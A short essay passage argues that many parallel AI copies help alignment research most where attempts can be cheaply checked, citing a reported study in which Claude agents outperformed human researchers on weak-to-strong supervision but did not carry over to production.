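Having many copies helps most when software can check each attempt using little compute, as it can for formal proofs. The copies then don't need exceptional judgement, as long as their attempts vary and some can succeed.

Some alignment problems are like this. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, with a score to measure their progress. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the work, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and ideal training in five days, while human researchers closed 23% in seven. The copies needed different starting directions to stop them from settling on the same ideas, and their method gave no significant improvement on a production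 version of Claude Sonnet.

When testing an idea takes an expensive experiment, copies can still help by writing code, analysing results and finding cheaper tests. But if they produce a million proposals, it becomes harder to choose the few worth testing, and one person with excellent research taste may contribute more than all the extra copies.

Even in conceptual alignment research, copies could do some parts of the work well, such as searching for a flaw in an argument. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of noticing the flaw, 100 copies would have a 99.4% chance of finding it, and people could often confirm it once it was pointed out. It is much harder to tell which of a million new arguments is right, or which question is worth asking. A few exceptional people could make those choices while the copies did the rest, but progress would then depend on how quickly they could read and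 think.
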